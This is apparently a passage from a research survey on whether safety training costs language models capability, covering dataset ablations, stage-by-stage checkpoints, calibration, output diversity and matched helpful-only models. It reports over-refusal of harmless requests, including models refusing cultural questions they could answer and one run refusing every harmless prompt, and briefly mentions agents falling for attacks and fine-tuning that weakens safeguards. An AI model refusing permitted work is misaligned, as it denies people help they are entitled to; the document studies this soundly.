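Researchers had varied the amount of safety data before Tülu 3. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team kept its helpfulness data fixed and added safety data in steps. The model became safer, and its average helpfulness score from a reward model stayed about the same, but it refused more harmless requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues mixed safety examples into ordinary instruction tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that such examples improve safety without degrading performance.

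A dose experiment can separate a real effect from chance better than simple removal can. If safety data lowers a skill, the loss should usually grow with the dose, whereas chance differences between runs would vary regardless of dose. A dose experiment can also find the point at which more examples add no safety and only cause refusals. These early models did not reason at length, so the results may not hold for models that do.

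### Adding one dataset at a time

Developers of more recent open models have tended to test datasets by adding them to a small starting mixture, which takes less compute than repeating a full run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 open models, describes two sets of these experiments. For the ordinary assistant, the team started with 100,000 general examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category. They averaged the results over eight tests, none of which measured safety.

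| Data added | Average of eight tests | Programming | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 14.0 | 56.0 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 14.6 | 74.1 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 18.3 | 54.0 |
| Coding | 28.7 | 26.8 | 57.3 |
| Science | 29.4 | 20.7 | 57.3 |
| General chat | 30.9 | 23.2 | 59.7 |

Safety data produced the lowest average, 2 points below the starting mixture. Almost all of the loss came from programming and following precise instructions. The model solved about 23 of 164 programming problems, down from about 38.

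However, other kinds of data lowered scores by similar amounts. Examples of precise instruction following lowered the programming score almost as much as safety data did, and mathematics data lowered the instruction-following score more than safety data did. Mathematics data still raised the overall average because two of the eight tests are mathematical. It lowered scores on the other six by about 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 for safety data. Any large addition seems to weaken this small model's skills in areas that the addition does not teach. Safety data ranked last partly because no test in the average measured what it taught.

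The second set of experiments, for the Olmo model that reasons at length, gave the opposite result. The safety examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and adding them raised the average of nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of this gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The safety content probably didn't cause that rise, because the starting mixture consisted of reasoning problems and several kinds of conversational data improved AlpacaEval by a similar amount. Without AlpacaEval, the average barely changed, from 41.7 to 41.9. Adding safety data lowered the programming score from 35.4 to 31.7, but adding ordinary chat lowered it more, to 28.7.

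These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of safety data in the final recipes. Safety examples made up as much as half of the test mixtures, compared with about 5% of the SFT data for the final Olmo 3 assistant and 4% for the reasoning model. The starting mixture for the assistant was also developed from the data for an earlier Olmo model that was quite safe, so it probably already contained some safety examples.

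Other recent recipes handle safety training separately from their data experiments. Meta removed each of seven instruction datasets in turn for its small model MobileLLM-Pro and adjusted the mixture based on the results. It then added a final stage of SFT and DPO to make the model safer and teach it to identify itself correctly. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that this stage lowered benchmark performance somewhat. Because the stage had two purposes, even an exact figure for the loss would not isolate the effect of safety training.

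### Safety examples for a computer-use agent

The most informative recent ablation concerns an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on recordings of completed tasks. They used three kinds of recording:

- 2,199 showed an agent completing an ordinary task, such as entering a formula in a spreadsheet.
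- 460 showed an agent completing a task despite a hazard, for example by noticing a fake website and going to the real one.
- 81 showed an agent refusing, because the request was harmful or there was no safe way to carry it out.

The team trained agents on different combinations of training data for the same number of steps. They measured ability with OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks. They measured safety with OS-BLIND, where the user's instructions are harmless but following them in that setting can cause harm. Attack avoidance is the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which the agent did not complete the harmful action.

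| Training recordings | OSWorld tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |

When the team added the 81 refusals to the ordinary and hazard recordings, attack avoidance rose from 13.0% to 66.3%. Incompetence can explain little of this rise, although an agent can also avoid an attack by failing at the task for some other reason. The original model completed fewer OSWorld tasks than any of the trained agents, yet it avoided only 5% of attacks.

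The effects on ability are much less certain. The reported percentages fit a test of about 360 tasks. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of two agents and $n$ is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 3.7 percentage points here. A difference should be about twice that size before anyone treats it as more than luck. The gain of 4.2 points from the hazard recordings is too small, and so is the loss of 3.5 points when the refusals join them. Even the fall from 49.7% to 43.2%, when more refusals replace the hazard recordings, does not quite reach the threshold. All the agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, but it would still not cover the variation between training runs.

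The data do rule out a very large loss of capability. Agents trained with and without the 81 refusals completed similar numbers of tasks, while their attack avoidance differed by more than 50 points. Both agents trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on refusals spent fewer steps on ordinary tasks.

The gain from the hazard recordings, if real, may have little to do with safety. Each recording shows an agent finishing an ordinary task, so it teaches computer use as well as caution. Kang and colleagues could separate the two effects by replacing the 460 hazard recordings with 460 new recordings of ordinary tasks. If success on OSWorld again rose to about 53%, the extra variety would explain the gain.

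The run with more refusals is a small test of how the number of refusals affects the results. The extra refusals did not improve attack avoidance, and the agent completed about 19 fewer OSWorld tasks than the one trained with the original 81. Xie's team found something similar with text models, where the first ten examples produced most of the safety. A developer worried about lost ability should probably look for the smallest number of refusals that works before removing them all.

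### Safety material in pretraining

Developers can also add safety material to the base model's training text. *Alignment Pretraining* compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some were also trained on synthetic articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When the team added this material throughout training, it made up about 1% of the text. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included ordinary safety examples.

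When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios if its pretraining was ordinary, and in 9% if it had been trained on the synthetic material throughout. The table gives its scores on four of the seven ability tests and averages recalculated from all seven.

| Pretraining text | Average of seven tests | MMLU | Easy science (ARC Easy) | GSM8K | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
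|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3 | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 |
| Most text about AI removed | 47.9 | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 |
| Aligned-AI text added throughout | 44.7 | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 |
| Added only in the last tenth | 47.1 | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 |
| Added only in the last 1% | 47.4 | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 |

An 11-point loss on each of two tests is not minimal for those skills, although the team calls this a minimal safety tax. PIQA questions have two options, so a score of 55% is little better than guessing. MMLU scores fell by 6 points in both versions that added the material late, though the team describes them as largely unchanged. That test has about 14,000 questions, too many for chance variation in the questions to explain the drop.

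It is less clear that the message of the added text caused the losses. Removing text about AI, without adding anything about good behaviour, also lowered the average by more than a point. The team notes that adding material throughout training changed the order of the other data, and it lacked the resources to repeat runs with new random seeds. It also trained a model on a similar quantity of synthetic text about misaligned AI, which would make an excellent control. If that model lost as much ability, the style or quantity of the synthetic text would explain the losses better than its message about safety, but the paper's main comparison of abilities leaves this model out.

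Maini and colleagues made broader changes to the pretraining of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness, rewrote some harmful passages to explain their context, and turned the worst material into refusals and moral lessons. They measured safety after fine-tuning each model on harmless arithmetic, which tends to weaken safeguards. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time with ordinary pretraining and 20.0% with all the rewritten text, refusals and lessons. Deleting the harmful text without replacing it raised the rate to 43.8%, perhaps because the training data then had no examples of how to handle such subjects.

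The average score on the nine tests hardly changed, from 42.8% with ordinary data to 42.9% with the full set of safety material. But some of the tests could not have shown much of a loss, because the model was already close to guessing. It scored about 20% on a common-sense test with five options and 27 to 29% on MMLU, which has four. On GSM8K, its score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, or about 30 fewer correct answers. The version with rewritten text but without the refusals and moral lessons scored 7.7%. A proportional loss would be much easier to measure on a model that is good at arithmetic, which is a reason to test the method on one.

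### What removing a dataset can miss

Removing a dataset usually also shortens training. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, controls for this by pairing every removal with a run that drops the same number of examples at random. If Tülu 3 had run the same check and a random cut of 111,000 examples had also lowered the eleven-test average by 0.6 points, that would have meant the safety data contributed about as much to general ability as any other data.

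Leave-one-out results can also be misleading when datasets overlap. Suppose a recipe contains two sets of refusals, either of which alone would make a model cut its solutions short and lose 8 points in mathematics. Removing one set doesn't raise the score, because the other still causes the full loss, so a developer who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are harmless. Lambert and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by removing all their safety datasets together, but they left in any refusals within the general data.

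The effect of a dataset can depend on the rest of the mixture in less obvious ways. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, adding refusals lowered OSWorld success by 0.6 points without the hazard recordings and by 3.5 points with them. This difference is well within the noise, but a real interaction would look the same. During preference optimisation for *Olmo 3*, increasing the share of coding prompts made the model worse at coding, so even the direction of an effect is hard to guess from a dataset's subject.

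The Tülu 3 ablation covers only SFT, and later training can change the result. Preference optimisation introduces another 64,000 safety prompts, so a model that had no safety data during SFT would still be trained on some, and might then lose capability in a way the ablation could not detect. The modest changes in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* are better evidence on this point, because that experiment removed safety data from both stages.

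Safety also keeps changing after SFT. On a second test in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the Olmo 3 assistant's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of post-training. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the OSWorld success rate of Kang and colleagues' agent from 49.7% to 54.2% and lowered its attack avoidance by only 2 points. An ablation at the SFT stage can therefore be accurate for that stage but misleading about both the safety and the ability of the final model.

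## Scores before and after each training stage

Developers often save a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Testing these checkpoints takes far less compute than training a new model without safety data, and it covers preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The scores show at which stage a loss happened, but the cause is harder to identify because each stage changes several things at once.

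### The comparisons that made the tax well known

Early studies mostly compared a model before and after RLHF. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending for a short passage.

Their remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during RLHF. They added gradients from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the quantity they maximised became, on average,

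$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log \pi(z)$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets how much it matters that the model can still predict it. The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for drift. The extra term reduced the losses on all four tests. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind it on reading comprehension and translation. The team also tried a stronger drift penalty, and even one 100 times the usual size did not bring the scores back. This may be because the penalty measures drift only on the prompts used for RLHF, which might seldom call for the skills that suffered.

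Because very little of this training was about safety, the losses are evidence about RLHF rather than about learning to refuse.

Lin and colleagues studied the problem in an open model in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). They took OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained it on conversations and then applied RLHF. As the model earned higher rewards, it got worse at reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation. The most effective remedy they found was to average the weights of the model from before RLHF with those from after it:

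$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the RLHF model, and smaller values restore more of the older skills but lose some of the reward. The trade-off improved further when the team chose different values of $\alpha$ for different layers.

This experiment involved more safety training than InstructGPT did, because its preference data came from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. But Lin and colleagues used the two kinds together, so their results do not show how much of the loss came from each. The success of averaging doesn't show this either, because averaging partly undoes every change that RLHF made to the weights, whether it came from helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons.

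OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so RLHF seemed not to have reduced GPT-4's capability. OpenAI did find that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are correct.

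The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers. On part of the MMLU test, GPT-4's error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy therefore went from less than one percentage point to about seven.

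GPT-4 had much more safety training than InstructGPT. OpenAI added safety-related prompts to RLHF and used automatic classifiers to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It did not publish what share of the training was for safety, and it gave scores only for the start and end of post-training, so the worse calibration could have come from any part of that process. Exam scores stayed about the same, but safety training could have lowered them while other training raised them.

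### Where output diversity disappears

Open models now come with checkpoints from every training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used those of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models to study the tendency of post-trained models to give much the same response each time, a side effect that ordinary test scores don't show. This matters to a user who wants ten different story ideas, and to developers who have a model solve a problem many times and take the most common answer. On school arithmetic, voting among 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the final reasoning model's by only 0.4, because the reasoning model's attempts were nearly all alike.

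In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks. They converted each response into a list of numbers, $e_i$, that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the responses were on average:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, and the cosine is 1 when two responses mean the same thing. A model that gives the same response 16 times scores zero. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

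| Stage | Reasoning model | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

DPO reduced diversity much more in the assistant than in the reasoning model, where it had little effect, yet both models ended with nearly the same diversity. They differed mainly in how much diversity was left when DPO began. SFT had already removed most of it from the reasoning model, so DPO had little left to remove. An estimate of DPO's effect based on only one model would therefore depend heavily on which model was used.

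For example, the base model's summaries of one set of news articles had a diversity score of 0.279. SFT cut the reasoning model's score to 0.083, and DPO lowered it only slightly more, to 0.059. The assistant still scored 0.223 after SFT, and DPO then cut that to 0.075.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that if a model already produces only a narrow range of responses, both responses in a DPO pair tend to be close to what it would write anyway, so training on them changes little. This explanation is plausible, but the two models' DPO data also differed. The assistant's data included longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. A cleaner test would apply identical DPO data to both SFT models.

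The assistant's SFT figure also depends on an unusual baseline. The table shows a 38% loss of diversity relative to the base model, but that loss is the combined result of two rounds of SFT. The developers started the assistant's SFT from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. The assistant's own SFT raised this to 62%, an increase of 24 points.

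Safety data probably doesn't explain why the two models lost diversity at different stages, since it made up a similarly small share of both models' SFT data. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the source of the training responses explains the difference instead. The reasoning model's training responses came from two related models, while the assistant's came from a wider range of sources. The researchers did not retrain either model on different data, so this remains a correlation.

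Even within one model, the stage that causes the largest loss depends on the task. DPO caused most of the loss in the assistant's news summaries. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, SFT cut the assistant's score from 0.408 to 0.141, and DPO then lowered it to 0.096. Safety training could plausibly matter more on such subjects, since it often teaches a standard cautious reply, but the study did not separate its effect.

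Some of the diversity was lost because the models made fewer kinds of mistakes, which is not a loss of ability. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained when the researchers compared only correct programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the model had narrowed its range of good answers. In story writing, the final models kept about 37% of the base model's diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Whether this counts as an alignment tax depends on whether the user wants one good story or many different ones.

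### The same recipe at two sizes

The stage with the largest loss can also vary with model size. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor of the older OLMo 2 models on a story-writing task. The branching factor is roughly the number of plausible ways a text could continue at each step.

| Model | Fall at SFT | Fall at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

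SFT narrowed the smaller model almost three times as much as the larger one, while DPO narrowed the larger one more. The SFT data cannot explain why SFT affected the two models differently, because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, describes a single mixture of 939,104 prompts for both sizes, including any safety examples.

The DPO data differed between the two models because the developers built a separate dataset for each size and included responses written by development versions of the models themselves. The larger model had also lost less during SFT, so its score had more room to fall during DPO. Differences in training settings or chance could have contributed too, since the comparison covers only one task and two models. Still, it shows that a developer cannot assume an SFT result from a small model will hold for a larger one.

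The choice of algorithm sometimes matters less than when it is applied. In another set of open checkpoints, SFT again caused the largest fall in branching factor. Researchers then trained the SFT model further with either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. Each lowered the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17.

### Confidence without new safety data

Researchers have studied calibration by stage much less. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. It treats the GPT-4 report as a rare exception.

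They also describe ways post-training could harm calibration even when it isn't aimed at safety. Assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own words than when a user supplies it, so the chat format may inflate confidence. Most tests also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. A developer who trains for high scores would then reward confident guesses.

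*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how much confidence can change without new safety data. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained further on the same collection of mathematics problems. The first learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, the second by reinforcement learning on whether its answers were right, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the larger model corrects the smaller one's own attempts word by word. These are alternative kinds of training rather than successive ones. The "three stages" in the study's subtitle are points in a single answer (before, during and after the reasoning).

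The first test was whether a model's confidence before it began to reason could predict which problems it would solve. The score is the chance that a solved problem gets a higher confidence than an unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. To test whether confidence in finished solutions was also useful, the researchers compared a vote among all of a model's solutions with a vote among the 10% in which it was most confident.

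| Model | Predicting success in advance | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model's early confidence misleading, because it was higher on the problems the model went on to fail. But the model's confidence in finished solutions became the most useful of the four. The other two kinds of training had the opposite pattern, and picking the most confident solutions made the results worse. These results make it hard to say whether post-training as a whole improved or harmed the model's confidence.

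Three of the four tests had only 30 or 40 problems each, but the reversal after reinforcement learning also appeared on the fourth, which has 500. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the first measure checks only whether confidence ranks the problems in the right order, which a model could do perfectly while being far too confident about all of them. The results therefore do not explain GPT-4's rise in calibration error. But they show that training only on mathematics can change a model's confidence a great deal, so a change in confidence is weak evidence against safety training. Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so researchers could measure the calibration error after each of its stages.

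### Refusals on cultural questions

The clearest stage-by-stage evidence about refusals comes from questions about social values. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues took 864 questions from two opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and put them to 26 models. In one version of the test, they told the model to imagine being a citizen of a particular country and asked for an answer on the survey's scale. They then compared it with the average answer of people there:

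$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\text{max}} - y_{\text{min}}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y_{\text{human}}$ is the average human answer, and the denominator is the length of the scale. If people average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 3, its accuracy is about 0.87.

The researchers classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, meaning that safety training often targets their subjects, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. They tested Olmo 3 32B at four checkpoints. The last column below is a new calculation from their figures.

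| Checkpoint | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of answers given | Accuracy with refusals scored as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.38 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

Refusals almost quadrupled between SFT and the end of training, while the answers the model did give became slightly more accurate. If refusals were counted as failures, the score would fall from 0.55 to 0.43 at the last stage, and nearly all of the drop would come from questions the model declined. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training suppressed the model's knowledge rather than erasing it.

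Selective refusal could have raised that average, so the researchers also compared accuracy on only the items that all four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO. But this comparison doesn't measure what the model knew on the items it refused.

To study those, the researchers looked at the model's probabilities at the moment it began to refuse. They took the probability of each valid answer as the first word of the response and rescaled these to add up to one. The average answer this implies is

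$$\hat{y} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rescaled probability of answer $k$. For example, a model about to write "I cannot answer this" might give answer 1 a rescaled probability of 0.7, answer 2 a probability of 0.2 and answer 3 a probability of 0.1. Its hidden answer would then be 1.4. When the researchers tried this method on questions the models did answer, the most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time.

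Across all the models, hidden answers to refused sensitive questions had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. The gap did not appear on 788 moderately sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general fault in the method, since such a fault should have produced a gap there too.

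This is reasonable evidence that models often have relevant information when they refuse. If they had lacked it, the hidden answers should have been worse than the open ones. But a gap of 0.028 is small, and the refused and answered questions were not matched. The models refused questions about homosexuality most often, and some survey answers on such subjects are very one-sided. If opinion across a region leans heavily one way, a model can score well with rough information about the region and little about any particular country. In a separate check, the hidden answers contained only weak information about the country named in the prompt.

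The small number of sensitive questions is a more serious limit. Testing many models and countries produces many thousands of responses, enough for a small gap to pass a statistical test easily, but all of those responses concern the same 29 questions, which the researchers chose themselves. To check their choice, they had three AI models rate every question for sensitivity and took the top quarter, 222 questions that included all of the original 29. The average gap in accuracy on this wider set was zero.

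Zahraei and colleagues take this as a sign that suppression affects only the narrow subjects that safety training targets. They may be right, but the first result may also have depended partly on which questions they picked. Part of that result also appeared on the wider set, where the full spread of hidden answers was still closer to the spread of human answers than the open answers were. Testing a new set of sensitive questions, chosen before anyone looks at the refusals, would help decide between the two explanations.

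The AI judge that labelled the responses also mislabelled some answers as refusals. When people reviewed 500 responses it had labelled as refusals, they found that 136 (27%) contained an answer. Typically the model had written that it had no data or no opinions and then given a number anyway. Correcting for this slightly widened the gap between hidden and open answers. It also slightly increased the extra refusals on sensitive questions in the later Olmo 32B checkpoints, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the rise in the table.

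The study defines "safety tax" as the difference between a model's refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, so it measures refusals rather than lost ability. It averaged 11.5 points for finished assistants. It was 25.3 points for the final Olmo 32B model and 9.8 for the final 7B, so related recipes again had different effects at different sizes. GPT-5 had almost no difference and answered the sensitive questions most accurately, so a model can evidently answer them well without refusing many.

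Safety data may not have caused the suppression. The base model already refused, or at least failed to answer, a fifth of the sensitive questions. Refusals then fell during SFT, for which Olmo 3's developers used tens of thousands of safety examples. The largest rise, of 17 points, came during reinforcement learning, for which they list no safety prompts.

### What a stage contains

Olmo 3's published data lets readers compare each stage's share of safety prompts with the scores that followed. These figures, from *Olmo 3*, are for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant. PopQA tests obscure facts, and AlpacaEval 2 rates open-ended chat.

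| After | Safety prompts in the stage | Safety score | Competition mathematics | PopQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5% | 89.5 | 65.1 | 16.5 | 21.8 |
| DPO | 10% | 89.9 | 79.6 | 20.7 | 43.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | None listed | 87.6 | 87.3 | 14.1 | 40.9 |

DPO, the stage with the largest share of safety prompts, raised all three ability scores. The clearest loss, 6.6 points on PopQA, came at the stage with no listed safety prompts. That loss is far larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. Someone trying to identify the effect of safety training from the scores alone would probably have picked the wrong stage. The scores also don't show that the safety prompts caused the gains at DPO, since those prompts were a tenth of the data and the rest included mathematics, coding and chat.

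The reinforcement learning stage may have included some safety training despite the "None listed" entry. About 19,000 of its prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT collection, which contains safety examples, and the developers do not say how many of those remained after filtering. An AI judge also scored the model's open-ended chat and might have rewarded cautious answers. Either could help explain why refusals on cultural questions rose at this stage.

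The developers of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model first stopped reinforcement learning after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300 steps on the same data. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The safety gain may not have caused that drop. The extra training listed no safety category, and it also raised the score on one test of following precise instructions by 20 points, so the model may have become worse at chat because it was learning to obey formatting rules. In an earlier experiment on the smaller model, the developers had found that reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone improved that skill but made chat worse.

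The training method affects scores even when the data stays largely the same. During development, the team took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on ten ability tests and trained it further on responses written by a larger Qwen model. SFT on these responses lowered the average to 64.5. DPO, which started from the same model and paired the same responses with worse ones from a very small model, raised the average to 72.9. Both methods used responses to safety prompts, which make up about 6% of the prompts in the final version of the dataset.

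A stage's effect also depends on what came before it. When the team applied reinforcement learning straight after SFT, the model's score on a coding test rose by 2.9 points. When DPO came in between, the score fell by 1.7 points during reinforcement learning but still ended higher than it did without DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team selected the practice problems to suit each starting model.

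Each stage therefore combines data, a training method and one or more aims, and starts from a model that earlier stages have already changed. Comparing checkpoints can narrow the search for a loss to one stage, which tells a developer where to look first. To attribute the loss to safety, the developer still needs an ablation of the safety data within that stage, like the one for Tülu 3's SFT, and then a rerun of the later stages.

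## Matched models with and without safety training, compared across languages

Training two models in parallel, with the same post-training except for the safety data, is a cleaner test than comparing checkpoints. Anthropic did something close to this in 2022, and OpenAI followed in 2024, reporting scores on standard tests. Both tested mainly in English. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages, because a capability loss that is barely noticeable in English could be larger in another language, such as Thai.

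### Helpful-only models

Bai and colleagues used RLHF for both their helpful-only models and those also trained for harmlessness, so RLHF itself cannot explain the differences. To compare models, contractors chatted with two at once and chose the better response at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If the helpful-only model leads by $\Delta$ points, the share of turns on which people prefer its response is about

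$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of zero gives 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Anthropic repeated the comparison in a follow-up project, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). As expected from the earlier work, the helpful-only model was more helpful and more harmful than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both papers plot the gap in helpfulness but don't give a number for it.

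The follow-up controlled for the choice of prompts. All its reinforcement learning runs used the same set of about 1.3 million, including many requests meant to provoke harm, so the safety prompts didn't displace any others. The models differed in which responses earned a reward. But the helpful-only model was rewarded for being helpful on harmful requests, which gave it some extra training in compliance, like OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o. It grew more harmful late in training, probably because it was becoming more willing to assist with dangerous tasks.

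Some of the lost helpfulness came from how Anthropic collected its harmlessness data. Contractors picked the more harmful of two responses, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult request well. Flat refusals scored well and were easy to learn, and early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues later replaced the human harmlessness labels with an AI model's judgements, based on 16 written principles. The resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive.

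Neither project compared the helpful-only models with the others on standard tests of ability. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, using three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second was also trained on safety data labelled by people, which made up about 3% of the SFT examples and 1% of the preference data. The third learned safety from rules. An AI grader checked its responses for features such as a short apology or judgmental language and adjusted the reward.

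| Test | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| Predicting the last word (Lambada) | 90.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| Sensible endings (HellaSwag) | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

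The ability scores have standard errors of 0.8 to 2 points, and none of the differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. A loss of a point or two could therefore have gone undetected. The tests also predate models that reason at length.

With human safety data, the model refused about 13 more of every 100 harmless requests, an increase in over-refusal that its ability scores did not reflect. In an earlier run, the model refused every harmless prompt in Mu and colleagues' own test set. They traced this to the preference data, which had too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. They had to repair the data before they could use it as a baseline, so the 13-point figure depends on how well they repaired it.

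The main experiment in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two styles of safety training to see which works better. It uses two models with the same amount of safety training and the same other data. One was trained to refuse, and the other to keep its output safe without necessarily refusing. Because both models had safety training, the experiment can show which style reduces capability less, but not how much safety training reduces capability overall.

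### A safety cost for each language

Counting refusals misses answers that are merely worse than they could have been. Yoon and colleagues therefore had an AI judge compare whole responses. They took a released assistant and a counterpart, which was the same model with its refusal behaviour removed, and defined the safety cost in language $L$ as

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{counterpart} \succ \text{original} \mid L)$$

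or how often the judge finds the counterpart's response more helpful. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was told to prefer the response that answered more of the request, and to give no credit for refusing or moralising. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and rated the difference on a five-point scale.

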